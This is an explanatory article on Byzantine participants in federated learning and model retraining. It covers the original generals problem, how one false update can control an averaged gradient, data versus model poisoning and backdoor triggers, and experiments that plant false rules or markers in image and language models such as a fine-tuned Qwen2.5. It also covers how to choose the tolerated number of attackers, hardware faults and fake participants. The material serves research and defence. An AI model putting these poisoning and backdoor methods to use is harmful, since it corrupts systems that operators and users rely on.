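# Byzantine Participants in Model Retraining and the Wrong Decisions They Cause

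## Byzantine participants, retraining and decision functions

In machine learning, a Byzantine participant is a contributor to a model's training that may send anything, because it has broken down or because someone hostile controls it. Retraining means changing a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) once the model is already in use, based on newly contributed data or parameter changes. A Byzantine participant in retraining can leave the model giving wrong answers, even though the training looked normal to whoever ran it. Mail filters, phone keyboards and the alarms that monitor industrial plants have all learned from contributors their operators could not fully trust.

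The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper on reliable computers, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. It describes a kind of failure that designers often overlooked, in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper illustrates the problem with several generals of the Byzantine army who have surrounded a city, can communicate only by messenger, and must settle on a common plan. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The procedure must bring all the loyal generals to the same plan and prevent a small number of traitors from leading them into a bad one. The choice of empire has no bearing on the definition. Lamport and colleagues first called the paper *The Albanian Generals Problem*, and changed the nationality after Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were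 Albanians outside Albania who might read it.

Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack", then hears from the second that the commander ordered "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell who the traitor is. Lamport and colleagues proved that when generals can send only unsigned messages, no procedure works unless more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

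"The Byzantine Generals Problem" does not try to define a "bad plan", because the idea is hard to formalise. Its example is a majority vote between attack and retreat. A few traitors can swing that vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. Machine learning mainly inherits this problem of preventing bad decisions, because contributors who all report to one trusted server cannot send different things to different parties. But each contributor sends a long list of numbers instead of voting on two options, and it is much less obvious what the majority opinion among such lists would be.

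The term entered machine learning in 2017. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) observed that designers of systems that spread training across many machines had largely ignored arbitrary failures. They assumed that up to f of n machines were Byzantine, and that these could see everything the others sent and cooperate with each other. The operator has to assume a value for f, since the number of Byzantine machines can't be known beforehand. They proved that a single Byzantine machine can defeat averaging, which was the usual way of combining contributions. Later that year, in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) applied the idea to phones and other devices belonging to the public, which an outside attacker can reprogram and control far more easily than a machine in a guarded data centre.

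A Byzantine participant need not be hostile. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes alongside deliberate attack, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) adds hardware defects and lost messages. A phone that returns garbage because of a faulty memory chip is as Byzantine as one that a criminal has taken over. The range of possible inputs is what matters to the server, and a method that withstands the worst of them will also withstand accidental faults.

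Biased datasets do not fit well on that list and are better treated separately. Suppose several hospitals train a model together and one of them treats much older patients than the rest. Its contribution will look odd, but the hospital is an honest participant because it has followed the procedure on its own real data. Such differences between honest participants' data are called heterogeneity. A rule that looks for odd contributions can easily discard this one by mistake.

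### Decision functions, and what makes one incorrect

A decision function is the rule from inputs to decisions that a model's trained parameters define. Take a mail filter. It computes a score s(x) for each message x, using its parameters θ, and blocks every message that scores above a threshold τ:

D(x) = block if s(x) > τ, and deliver otherwise.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, also describe security software in general as a classifier, a function that labels each input 1 (harmful) or 0 (benign). Its errors are false positives, which are benign inputs labeled 1, such as a blocked email from the bank, and false negatives, which are harmful inputs labeled 0.

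Small changes in the parameters can change many decisions. A crude filter might add up a weight for each word it recognises and block any message that scores above 5. If "urgent" has a weight of 2 and "invoice" a weight of 1, a message containing both scores 3 and goes through. If retraining then raises the weight of "invoice" to 4, the same message scores 6 and the filter blocks it. It also blocks every other message containing "invoice" that used to score above 2. The threshold is still 5, and an engineer who compared the code before and after retraining would find no difference.

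The natural standard for judging whether such a change is an error is the decision function that training on the honest contributions alone would have produced. A decision function is incorrect where its decisions differ from that function's. El Mhamdi and colleagues define the aim of Byzantine machines in nearly the same terms, as making learning settle in a different state from the one it would have reached without an adversary.

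A wrong decision in this sense is different from a mistake about the world. A spam filter trained only on honest contributions will still let some spam through, because its data were limited or the spam was clever, and no defence against Byzantine participants will fix that. The definition is also hard to apply, because the honest-only function comes from a training run that never took place, and the operator cannot perform that run without knowing who was honest. Training usually involves random draws of examples, so even two entirely honest runs may disagree about a few borderline messages. A departure from the honest-only function therefore has to be larger or more systematic than that before it suggests Byzantine influence.

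### How outside contributions get into a model

Participants can contribute in two common ways, and the operator's view of them differs a good deal between the two.

In federated learning the participants keep their data. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, define it as a technique with which several entities learn a shared model without exchanging their local data, and they point to production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. The work goes in rounds. The server begins a round by sending the current parameters, θ, to the n participants. Each honest participant runs the model on its own examples and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter showing how fast the model's error would grow if that parameter increased. It sends this list back as its update. A Byzantine participant sends whatever list it likes, or nothing. The server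 then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that combines the n updates V₁, …, Vₙ into one, and moves the parameters a small step γ against the result, so as to reduce the error:

θ(next) = θ − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The next round starts from the new parameters. If a participant sends no update, Blanchard and colleagues have the server substitute a list of zeros, whereas Chen and colleagues let it substitute any value and treat the participant as Byzantine. Many systems also reduce communication by letting each participant take several training steps locally and send the total change in the parameters. In every version, the server receives updates but never the examples used to compute them. This is the method's attraction, but it also rules out the most obvious check on a suspicious contributor, which is to look at the data.

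Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a present-day system of this kind. The system was still a test project when Chen and colleagues wrote about it in 2017. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that had trained on user data used federated learning. These small models predict the next word, complete phrases and interpret swipe typing. Google first trains them on public or synthetic text, then adapts them to what people type without that text leaving their phones. It combines this with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone could learn about one user from the finished model. Differential privacy protects the contributors but does not establish that their contributions were genuine.

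The other form is older and simpler. One operator holds all the data, trains a model centrally and deploys it. While the model is in use, the operator labels some of the new cases or later finds out what they really were. The operator then periodically retrains the model on some or all of the old and new data together. Barreno and colleagues describe this cycle for security software and point out that anyone who can send inputs to the system can supply part of its next training set. These participants may never have agreed to take part, since anyone who sends an email may contribute training data to the filter that processes it.

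*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how an attacker can corrupt detectors that monitor industrial control systems, such as those in factories and utilities, for signs of a cyberattack. Operators often retrain these detectors on data collected during operation because a plant's normal signals shift over time. While the data is being collected, the attacker feeds in signals like those that corrupted sensors would produce in a real attack. The retrained detector then classifies such signals as normal, and its score stays under the alarm threshold when the real attack comes.

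Here the operator can inspect the examples, which a federated server cannot do. But the operator often cannot reliably tell who supplied each example or how many came from the same source.

### False data, false updates and the damage they do

A Byzantine participant with a specific goal can pursue it in two ways. One is data poisoning, which corrupts the examples or labels that the ordinary training procedure then learns from. Vassilev and colleagues note that it works against every style of machine learning. A poisoner who does not control the labels has to do the damage with the examples alone. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malicious software, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process may determine whether the file is labeled malicious.

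Model poisoning means sending a false update directly, regardless of the data. It occurs mostly in federated learning, where participants send updates, although a supplier who tampers with a model before handing it over does something similar. The owner of a single phone could poison the data by mislabelling the pictures on it and leaving the training program alone, or poison the model by replacing the program and sending an invented list of numbers. Model poisoning gives the attacker at least as much freedom as data poisoning, since the attacker can always work out which update the mislabelled pictures would have produced and send that. El Mhamdi and colleagues treat both as Byzantine behaviour.

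Whichever method the attacker uses, the harm to the decision function takes one of three shapes.

The least targeted harm a Byzantine participant can cause through retraining is a general loss of accuracy. Barreno and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to make a mail filter useless and sends it spam full of words common in legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this kind of damage usually shows up in routine performance measures because so many decisions change at once. The operator may still not notice it right away.

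Errors on chosen cases are much harder to notice. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell them apart. If it retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the pitch will get through. Vassilev and colleagues record a comparable real incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify that family.

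Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such errors. If an attacker causes wrong decisions on ten messages in a test set of 100,000, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, which is well within the noise of ordinary retraining. The test set may well contain none of the messages the attacker targets.

A backdoor is a learned error that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture or an odd phrase at the foot of an email. Experimenters have planted backdoors in models for images, speech and text. The attacker needs access during training, to teach the model the association, and again afterwards, to add the feature to the inputs they want the model to get wrong. They need not choose those inputs in advance. An email filter with a backdoor will pass any message containing the odd phrase, including messages written after retraining, and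 can still treat other mail as it would have without the attack.

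## How bad updates become wrong decisions

The server combines a false update with the honest ones and uses the result to change the model's parameters. This moves the boundary between the inputs the model blocks and those it allows. Every input between the old and new boundaries then gets the opposite decision from before.

The harm can grow or shrink at each step. The aggregation rule determines how much of the false update survives, and the learning rate scales the surviving part. The number of wrong decisions then depends on how many inputs lie near the decision boundary, so a small shift where there are many inputs can cause more wrong decisions than a large shift where there are few or none.

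### What one participant can do to an average

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one Byzantine machine can defeat averaging covers every rule that computes a weighted sum of the updates,

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where no weight λ is zero. The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let U be any vector whatever, and let participant n be Byzantine. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

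When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest updates cancel and F = U, so a single participant has chosen the entire combined update.

Adding honest participants does not help, because the attacker can send a larger vector. Weighting participants by dataset size does not help either, since the proof holds for any non-zero weights. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would work, but the server would have to know who the attacker is. The server instead needs a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as the median.

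The proof assumes that the Byzantine participant sees the honest updates before it sends its own. A hacked phone seems unlikely to have that access, but in practice a good guess is enough. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) describe an attack that relies only on what the server sends to everyone. A participant that kept the previous round's parameters can calculate how the model changed, subtract its own contribution, and recover the sum of everyone else's updates. That sum usually changes little between rounds, so the attacker uses it to predict the next one and sends whatever update would move the model to its target. For one common type of federated system, with convex losses (bowl-shaped error functions with no false minima) and a small enough constant learning rate, they proved that the shared model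 converges exactly to the attacker's target.

### Ten participants and one threshold

Suppose retraining adjusts only the mail filter's threshold, w. Nine honest participants have mail that favours thresholds of 4.6, 4.7 and so on up to 5.4, with a mean of 5.0. A participant whose data favour the threshold c measures its error as ½(w − c)², so its gradient is w − c. The server takes the plain average of the gradients and uses a learning rate of 0.5. With only these nine participants, training settles at w = 5.0, where their gradients cancel. The filter with this threshold is the honest-only decision function.

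Now a tenth, Byzantine participant joins while the threshold stands at 5.0, and sends a gradient of −60. The honest gradients add up to zero, so the average of the ten is −6, and the threshold moves to

5.0 − 0.5 × (−6) = 8.0.

If 2% of messages score in each band of 0.1 between 5.0 and 8.0, the thirty bands together hold 60% of all messages. The filter used to block these messages and now delivers them.

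This damage fades if the attacker stops. If the server counts the missing updates as zero, the honest gradients pull the threshold back to 6.65, 5.91 and 5.50 in the next three rounds, and after six rounds it is within 0.1 of where it started. A single false update therefore does most harm in the last round before the operator deploys the model. To hold the threshold at 8.0, the attacker has to send −27 in every round to offset nine honest gradients averaging 3. Any server that compared sizes would notice either that −27 or the −60 sent at a threshold of 5.0, where the honest gradients all lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

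The tenth participant could instead follow the training procedure exactly, using false data that favour a threshold of 9. Its gradient in the first round is 5 − 9 = −4. The ten favoured thresholds have a mean of 5.4, so the filter moves to 5.2, 5.3, 5.35 and so on until it settles at 5.4. Four bands lie between 5.0 and 5.4, so 8% of decisions change. That is much less than 60%, but the error lasts for as long as the participant keeps contributing, and inspecting the participant's software would not reveal the attack.

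### Training that settles in the wrong place

The 5.4 result is an instance of something general. Write L for the error on the honest data, θ for the parameters and θ* for the point where L is smallest. Suppose that Byzantine participants add a constant vector b to the combined gradient in every round. Each step is then

θ(next) = θ − γ(∇L(θ) + b),

where ∇L is the honest gradient and γ the learning rate.

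Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable but Wrong* that, under standard conditions, training still converges when every gradient carries the same bias b. If two runs start from different parameters, each step subtracts the same γb from both, where γ is the step size. The bias therefore cancels out of the distance between them, which shrinks as quickly as it would in honest training. All runs converge to a single point, where ∇L(θ) + b = 0. At the honest solution ∇L is zero, so the runs converge to a different point whenever b is not zero.

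How far away it lies depends on the curvature of L, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the curvature is at least m in every direction. Moving a distance d from θ* then changes the gradient by at least m × d. The gradient is zero at θ* and has size |b| at the resting point, so m × d cannot exceed |b|, and

d ≤ |b| / m.

In the threshold example, the average gradient with the false data is w − 5.4, which equals (w − 5.0) − 0.4. The bias is −0.4 and the curvature is 1, so the threshold shifts by 0.4, the maximum the bound allows. If the curvature were 0.1, the same bias could move the threshold by 4, so the parameters that the honest data barely constrain are the easiest to shift.

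The operator of such a system sees nothing odd. In the example, the combined gradients are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and so on towards zero, the same sequence an honest run would produce if it started 0.4 below its answer. Shrinking updates show only that training is close to some resting point, which may be the wrong one. The proof relies on the curvature assumption, which neural networks generally violate, so for them it explains what can happen, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

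### Experiments with built-in errors

Zhang and colleagues ran several such experiments, injecting the biases themselves under controlled conditions. The experiments involved no attacker and no server combining updates from separate participants. The results are therefore evidence about what a persistent bias does once it is in the training signal, but not about how easily a Byzantine participant could put it there.

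Their simplest case uses 433 real chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. About half show an enlarged heart and the rest are normal. The experimenters picked training images in which every enlarged heart was X-rayed from front to back and every normal one from back to front. They changed no labels or pixels. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images chosen in the same way. On 53 test images that broke the link between disease and direction, its accuracy fell to about 40%. This is worse than guessing and suggests that the model had mostly learned to recognise how the X-ray was taken. The problem did not appear in validation because the validation and training sets contained the same false association. An operator who draws validation data from the contributors' own data runs the same risk.

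Another experiment created a feedback loop with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After 30 clean passes through the data, the experimenters began changing the labels of automobile images, each with a probability of one half. The new label was the incorrect class that the model currently rated most likely. The training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training labels, rose briefly and then fell. Average accuracy on automobiles ended between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the loop ran. Results varied greatly between repeated runs, and accuracy did not decline steadily over time.

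In the same set of experiments, accuracy on automobiles ended between 92% and 94% when the experimenters flipped half of the automobile labels at random. Random wrong labels probably scatter across the other classes, which would leave "automobile" as the most common label for a picture of a car. The feedback loop produced a similar number of wrong labels but did more damage because it pushed them towards classes the model already confused with cars.

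The damage also depended on how often the learning signal was reversed. For simulated robots learning to hop and walk, the experimenters flipped the signal's sign at random. Flipping it 30% of the time had weak or inconsistent effects, while flipping it 70% of the time cut performance by about 98% in the longest runs.

The language-model experiment is closest to ordinary retraining. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After 500 training steps on clean data, they multiplied the correct answers by 1.25 for every training question that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. These questions made up 40% of the training set, and the answers to the rest stayed correct.

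| Steps on corrupted data | Training loss | Accuracy on the corrupted question types | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

As the model learned the false rule, its loss fell by a factor of more than thirty and it lost nearly all its ability to answer the corrupted question types correctly. In a second version, the model's own answers helped decide whether each question kept its true or its false answer in the next stage of training, and accuracy on those question types still fell to 13.4%. A test on clean data would have easily caught either failure. But most attackers could not hope to control anywhere near 40% of the training data.

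Two further experiments tested whether more data would correct an established error. In the first, a program searched a five-dimensional space for the best region and came to prefer a broad, easily found region A to a narrow, remote region B, although B's true average was better. The experimenters then gave the program extra, accurate observations. Up to ten observations from random places did not correct the ranking in any of 19 runs. A single observation from near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five observations from there corrected it in all 19.

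The other experiment added a small marker to the corner of automobile images during training, so the model learned to treat the marker as a sign of a car. Adding the marker to pictures of other things then changed 33.5% of the model's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without it. The experimenters continued training with 50 correction examples, half of them clean images of cars and half images of other objects with the marker and their true labels. This reduced sensitivity to the marker by 23.4 percentage points, while training on the same images without the marker reduced it by only 8.7 points.

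This qualifies the threshold example, in which honest participants undo the damage within a few rounds of the attacker leaving because all of their data bear on the one parameter that the attacker moved. An error in a region that ordinary data seldom reach has nothing to correct it. The experimenters also knew in advance which error to look for, whereas an operator who suspects Byzantine influence usually does not.

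### When false data can do the work of a false update

The threshold example suggests that data poisoning can do as much harm as false updates, even though a false update can take any value. An attacker that sends −27 in every round holds the threshold at 8.0. A dataset that favours a threshold of 35 has the same effect, because the mean of the ten favoured thresholds is then (45 + 35)/10 = 8.0. An attacker that can supply any data can reach any threshold.

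Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022. In the systems they studied, each participant trains a local model on its own data, a penalty ties the local models to a shared one, and the server adjusts the shared model. Their theorem covers false gradients that settle towards a fixed value. If such gradients can bring the shared model to some target, then a dataset exists that brings it as close to the target as the attacker wants, and the reverse also holds. The construction has two steps:

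1. The attacker finds the local model that would pull on the shared model exactly as hard as the false gradient does.
2. It uses that local model to label a large number of examples, then trains on them honestly. With enough examples, training recovers the local model, and the pull comes with it.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a system in which any participant who supplies enough data ends up with the local model those data imply. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition. Designers would normally want this property because it rewards people for contributing, but it also allows the attack to work.

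In one attack tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ten honest participants held 60,000 images between them. The attacker's 2,000 images, about 3.3% as many, were enough to make the shared model classify each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on, with each 9 classified as a 0. Some of those images had pixel values outside the normal range. A version restricted to normal values also worked but needed much more data.

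Data poisoning is hard to audit because a poisoner can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly. When there is no clear right answer, as in deciding which posts are abusive, the poisoner can also claim that the data reflect its honest opinion.

The theorem does not cover deep neural networks as a whole. Swapping two neurons in a network changes its parameters without changing its answers, so the data cannot determine a unique local model. But operators often adapt an existing model by retraining only its last layer, and the theorem essentially applies in that case, provided the attacker can produce inputs with whatever internal representation it needs.

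Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied full networks experimentally. In each round, their attacker computed the false gradient it wanted to send, then adjusted a set of fake images until they produced a gradient as close to it as possible. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of each batch made training break down in three runs out of four. The attacker could see the model's current parameters and insert fresh images at every step, which is much more access than someone who uploads a few files to a website would have.

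Their results also show the limits of poisoning. Direct false gradients at the same 1% cut the network's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, whether the server used plain gradient descent or Adam, a popular training method that rescales each step. Against Adam, poisoned images making up 20% of the data lowered the best accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though training took several times longer to get there. One reason is that a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and a typical network has far more parameters, so images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients, and the one the attacker wants may not be among them.

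*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the best guarantees on training error that any method can give when f of n participants are corrupt. For a broad class of losses, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to f/n and to the differences between honest participants' data, whether the corrupt participants send arbitrary updates or only poison their data. By this measure, protecting against arbitrary updates does not weaken the guarantee compared with protecting against poisoned data alone.

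False updates can do more harm than data poisoning on data the model has not seen. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, since a model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new ones. With f Byzantine participants out of n, data poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Once a third or more of the participants are Byzantine, false updates add instability of at least order √(f/(n − f)), which is larger. In the proof, the Byzantine participants watch the run and switch to a wildly different value as soon as they detect that one honest example has changed. A poisoner that committed to its dataset before training cannot react this way. The paper does not prove a matching lower bound for smaller numbers of Byzantine participants, so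 the size of the gap in that case is still uncertain.

Averaging can also perform better when attackers can corrupt only their data than when they can send arbitrary updates. If scores in the threshold example can only run from 0 to 10, the tenth participant's false data can favour a threshold of 10 at most, and the filter settles no higher than 5.5. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the error of the plain average is of the best possible order when attackers can corrupt only labels and honest participants' data differ enough. The proof does not cover a server that accepts updates it cannot check, because those updates need not come from data at all.

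An operator who holds all the data centrally is in a better position, but the mechanism is the same. Training on a poisoned example means computing its gradient and averaging it with the others, so the operator's own machine produces the false update. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to argue that better ways of combining updates also matter for training on a single machine.

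## Deciding how many participants may misbehave, and in what ways

Any method of combining updates comes with a condition, usually that at most f of the n participants in a round are Byzantine. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails too. The value of f is an assumption, one of seven that the operator should write down before choosing a method:

- how many participants are Byzantine, in the whole population and in any one round
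- whether they control only their data or also the updates they send
- what they know about the model, the aggregation rule and the other participants' updates
- whether they work together
- how often the server selects them
- whether one party can register as many participants
- whether the server itself is trustworthy

The number of participants who may misbehave depends partly on how they misbehave. Anyone can type false text into a phone (data poisoning), but sending a false update (model poisoning) requires breaking into the phone's software, so an attacker who needs false updates will usually control fewer phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) puts the realistic ceiling for a large public system at about 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

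Assumptions about what attackers know and whether they collude matter less than they seem to for an operator who relies on a proof. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) states the standard definition of a robust aggregation rule, which requires the rule's error to stay within a bound whatever the Byzantine participants send. This already covers attackers who see everything and coordinate perfectly. The assumptions matter a great deal to an operator who relies on experiments, because an attack that needs to see the honest updates may do severe damage in a simulation but be impossible in a real deployment.

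### Why f must stay below half

Suppose ten participants are retraining the mail filter's threshold. Five send gradients that favour a threshold of 5.0, and the other five favour 9.0. Either group could be the honest one, with the other lying. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so any rule it applies gives the same answer. An answer of 5.0 is badly wrong if the second group is honest, and a compromise of 7.0 is wrong whichever group is honest.

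The definition that Allouah and colleagues use gives the same result. It requires the output to be close to the average of every group of n − f updates, relative to how much the updates in that group differ. Suppose n = 10 and f = 5, and five participants send one update while the other five send a different one. The updates within each of these two groups are identical, so the output would have to equal both averages at once, which is impossible. A larger f makes the problem worse, because the honest participants are then a minority.

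If participants are evenly split between two thresholds, the operator can use trusted data to choose between them. For example, it can check which threshold correctly sorts fifty messages that it labelled itself. Without trusted data, fewer than half of the participants must be Byzantine (f < n/2). Lamport and colleagues needed more than two-thirds to be loyal, but the requirement is weaker here because everyone reports to one trusted server.

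### From a population to a single round

In large systems, the server samples only some of the participants in each round. The limit f applies to that sample, whose make-up varies by chance.

Suppose an attacker controls 1% of a very large population and the server draws 100 participants at random in each round. On average one of them is Byzantine. The chance that a round contains more than f is

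1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to f,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from 100. For f = 4 this comes to 0.34%, or about 3 rounds in 1,000.

| Limit f per round | Share of rounds that exceed it | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | almost certain |
| 4 | 0.34% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.053% | 41% |
| 6 | 0.007% | 7% |
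| 7 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

So a limit of 4, which sounds generous when the average is 1, will almost certainly fail at some point in a run of 1,000 rounds. One bad round may not matter much if honest updates can repair the damage afterwards. But Allouah and colleagues point out that no learning guarantee survives a round in which Byzantine participants exceed the limit, because they can then control the rule's output. They therefore ask for a limit that holds in all T rounds with probability p, and they prove that this is so whenever

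n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D,

where n is the sample size and D measures how far the tolerated share f/n lies above the true share in the population (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). For 1,000 rounds and p = 99%, the formula gives f = 9 in this example. The exact calculation gives 7, so the formula errs on the safe side.

Small samples are dangerous because Byzantine participants can make up a large share of them by chance. If one of 100 participants is an attacker and the server samples one participant per round, the chance of never picking the attacker in 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000. Allouah and colleagues tested sample size on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with 150 participants, 30 of them Byzantine. Over 500 rounds, training failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 participants per round. With 15 Byzantine participants out of 150, their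 method called for sampling at least 26 participants per round and tolerating up to 11 Byzantine ones. The operator therefore has to tolerate 42% Byzantine participants in a sample of 26, even though they make up only 10% of the population.

Larger samples narrow that gap only up to a point. With 1,000 participants, a fifth of them Byzantine, and 500 rounds, a sample of about 200 is enough to bring the error down to the best possible order.

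All of this assumes the server selects devices at random. Real servers also drop any that respond too late, so fast, well-connected devices are overrepresented. An attacker who simulates phones on a rented computer could keep them always available, so they would make up a larger share of each round than of the population.

### What a wrong f costs

Some aggregation rules need f, the assumed number of Byzantine participants, as an input. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, list Krum and the trimmed mean among them, whereas the median does not need f. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest.

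In the threshold example, nine honest participants send gradients from −0.4 to 0.4 and the threshold starts at 5.0. Suppose two Byzantine participants join and each send −60. If the operator sets f = 2, the rule discards both false updates and the threshold moves to 5.05. If the operator sets f = 1, one false update survives and the threshold moves to 8.36, so underestimating f by one loses most of the protection.

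Setting f too high can discard honest participants' contributions even when nobody is attacking. Suppose all ten participants are honest, but eight have mail that favours a threshold of 5.0 and two have mail that favours 9.0. The plain average settles at 5.8. The trimmed mean settles at 5.5 with f = 1 and at 5.0 with f = 2, where the two unusual participants have no effect on the result. Allouah and colleagues warn in their impact statement that filtering may discard minority perspectives.

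The median does not require choosing f, but it still fails once more than half the updates are false. Yue and colleagues studied a server that knows neither the number of attackers nor their methods, and had it switch between several rules during training. This held up well against existing attacks, but they then designed a new attack that reduced the model's accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with the best earlier ones. They concluded that operators should not regard existing defences as secure.

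### Faults without malice

If a thermometer in one factory sticks at 40 degrees, the factory's computer may follow the training procedure perfectly on false readings. This has the same effect as data poisoning, though nobody intends it. A software bug can be worse because it can affect many participants at once. The sampling calculation assumes that each draw is independent, but a bug in an app update reaches every phone that installs it, and the Byzantine share could go from nearly nothing to more than half in a week. No choice of f protects against that, but releasing updates to a few participants at a time would.

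Engineers have measured hardware faults much more carefully, mostly in the training of large language models. The worrying kind is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older random memory errors. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 processors, so at that rate around 16 would be faulty. The company attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

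In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied these faults on 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had pulled from service. They ran identical training on each faulty machine and a healthy one, so that any difference had to come from the fault. Most of the errors were small. The worst machine's gradients were off by at most 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. In training from scratch, the loss looked nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, although the parameters drifted steadily apart.

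Then they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they did when the training data was reordered. But on three machines the loss spiked during one of the tasks. Two of the models recovered. On the third machine the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's. A false update just before deployment can therefore ruin a model even without an attacker.

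In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in a processor's matrix multiplications, far more often than real chips fail, to see which faults do damage. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had measurable effects. Faults while the model was computing its answers mostly did no lasting harm, but faults while it was computing gradients could raise the gradient's size from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹. A server that averages gradients would pass such a number on to every machine in the run.

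An operator who owns the machines can repeat their calculations. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step whenever their detector finds a suspicious update. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a spare machine that recomputes the work of one other machine at each step and compares the gradients. Neither method works in federated learning when participants keep their data private, since nobody else can repeat their calculations.

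Detection is still incomplete. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a set of checks raised only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. The checks caught 71% of the faults that the experimenters injected into the forward pass of one small language model and 63% in another. On the first model, they caught 86% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 43% of those that corrupted ten. The missed faults are therefore mostly small, and Ma and colleagues found that small faults are usually but not always harmless. Hardware faults are the easy case for choosing f because they are rare and uncoordinated. Setting f to one or two per round would cover nearly all of them.

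### One party with many identities, and servers that fail

An attacker who can't take over real participants may be able to create fake ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that only 1% of such devices run the target app. A genuine participant with real data then costs $100, while a fake one costs only $1 because the attacker can install the app on any hijacked device.

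The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 1,000 genuine participants. The server drew 25 of them in each round and used the median to combine updates. In each case below, the attacker controlled 20% of all participants.

| Attacker's participants | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 invented | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 hijacked, 249 invented | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 hijacked | $20,000 | 10.6% |

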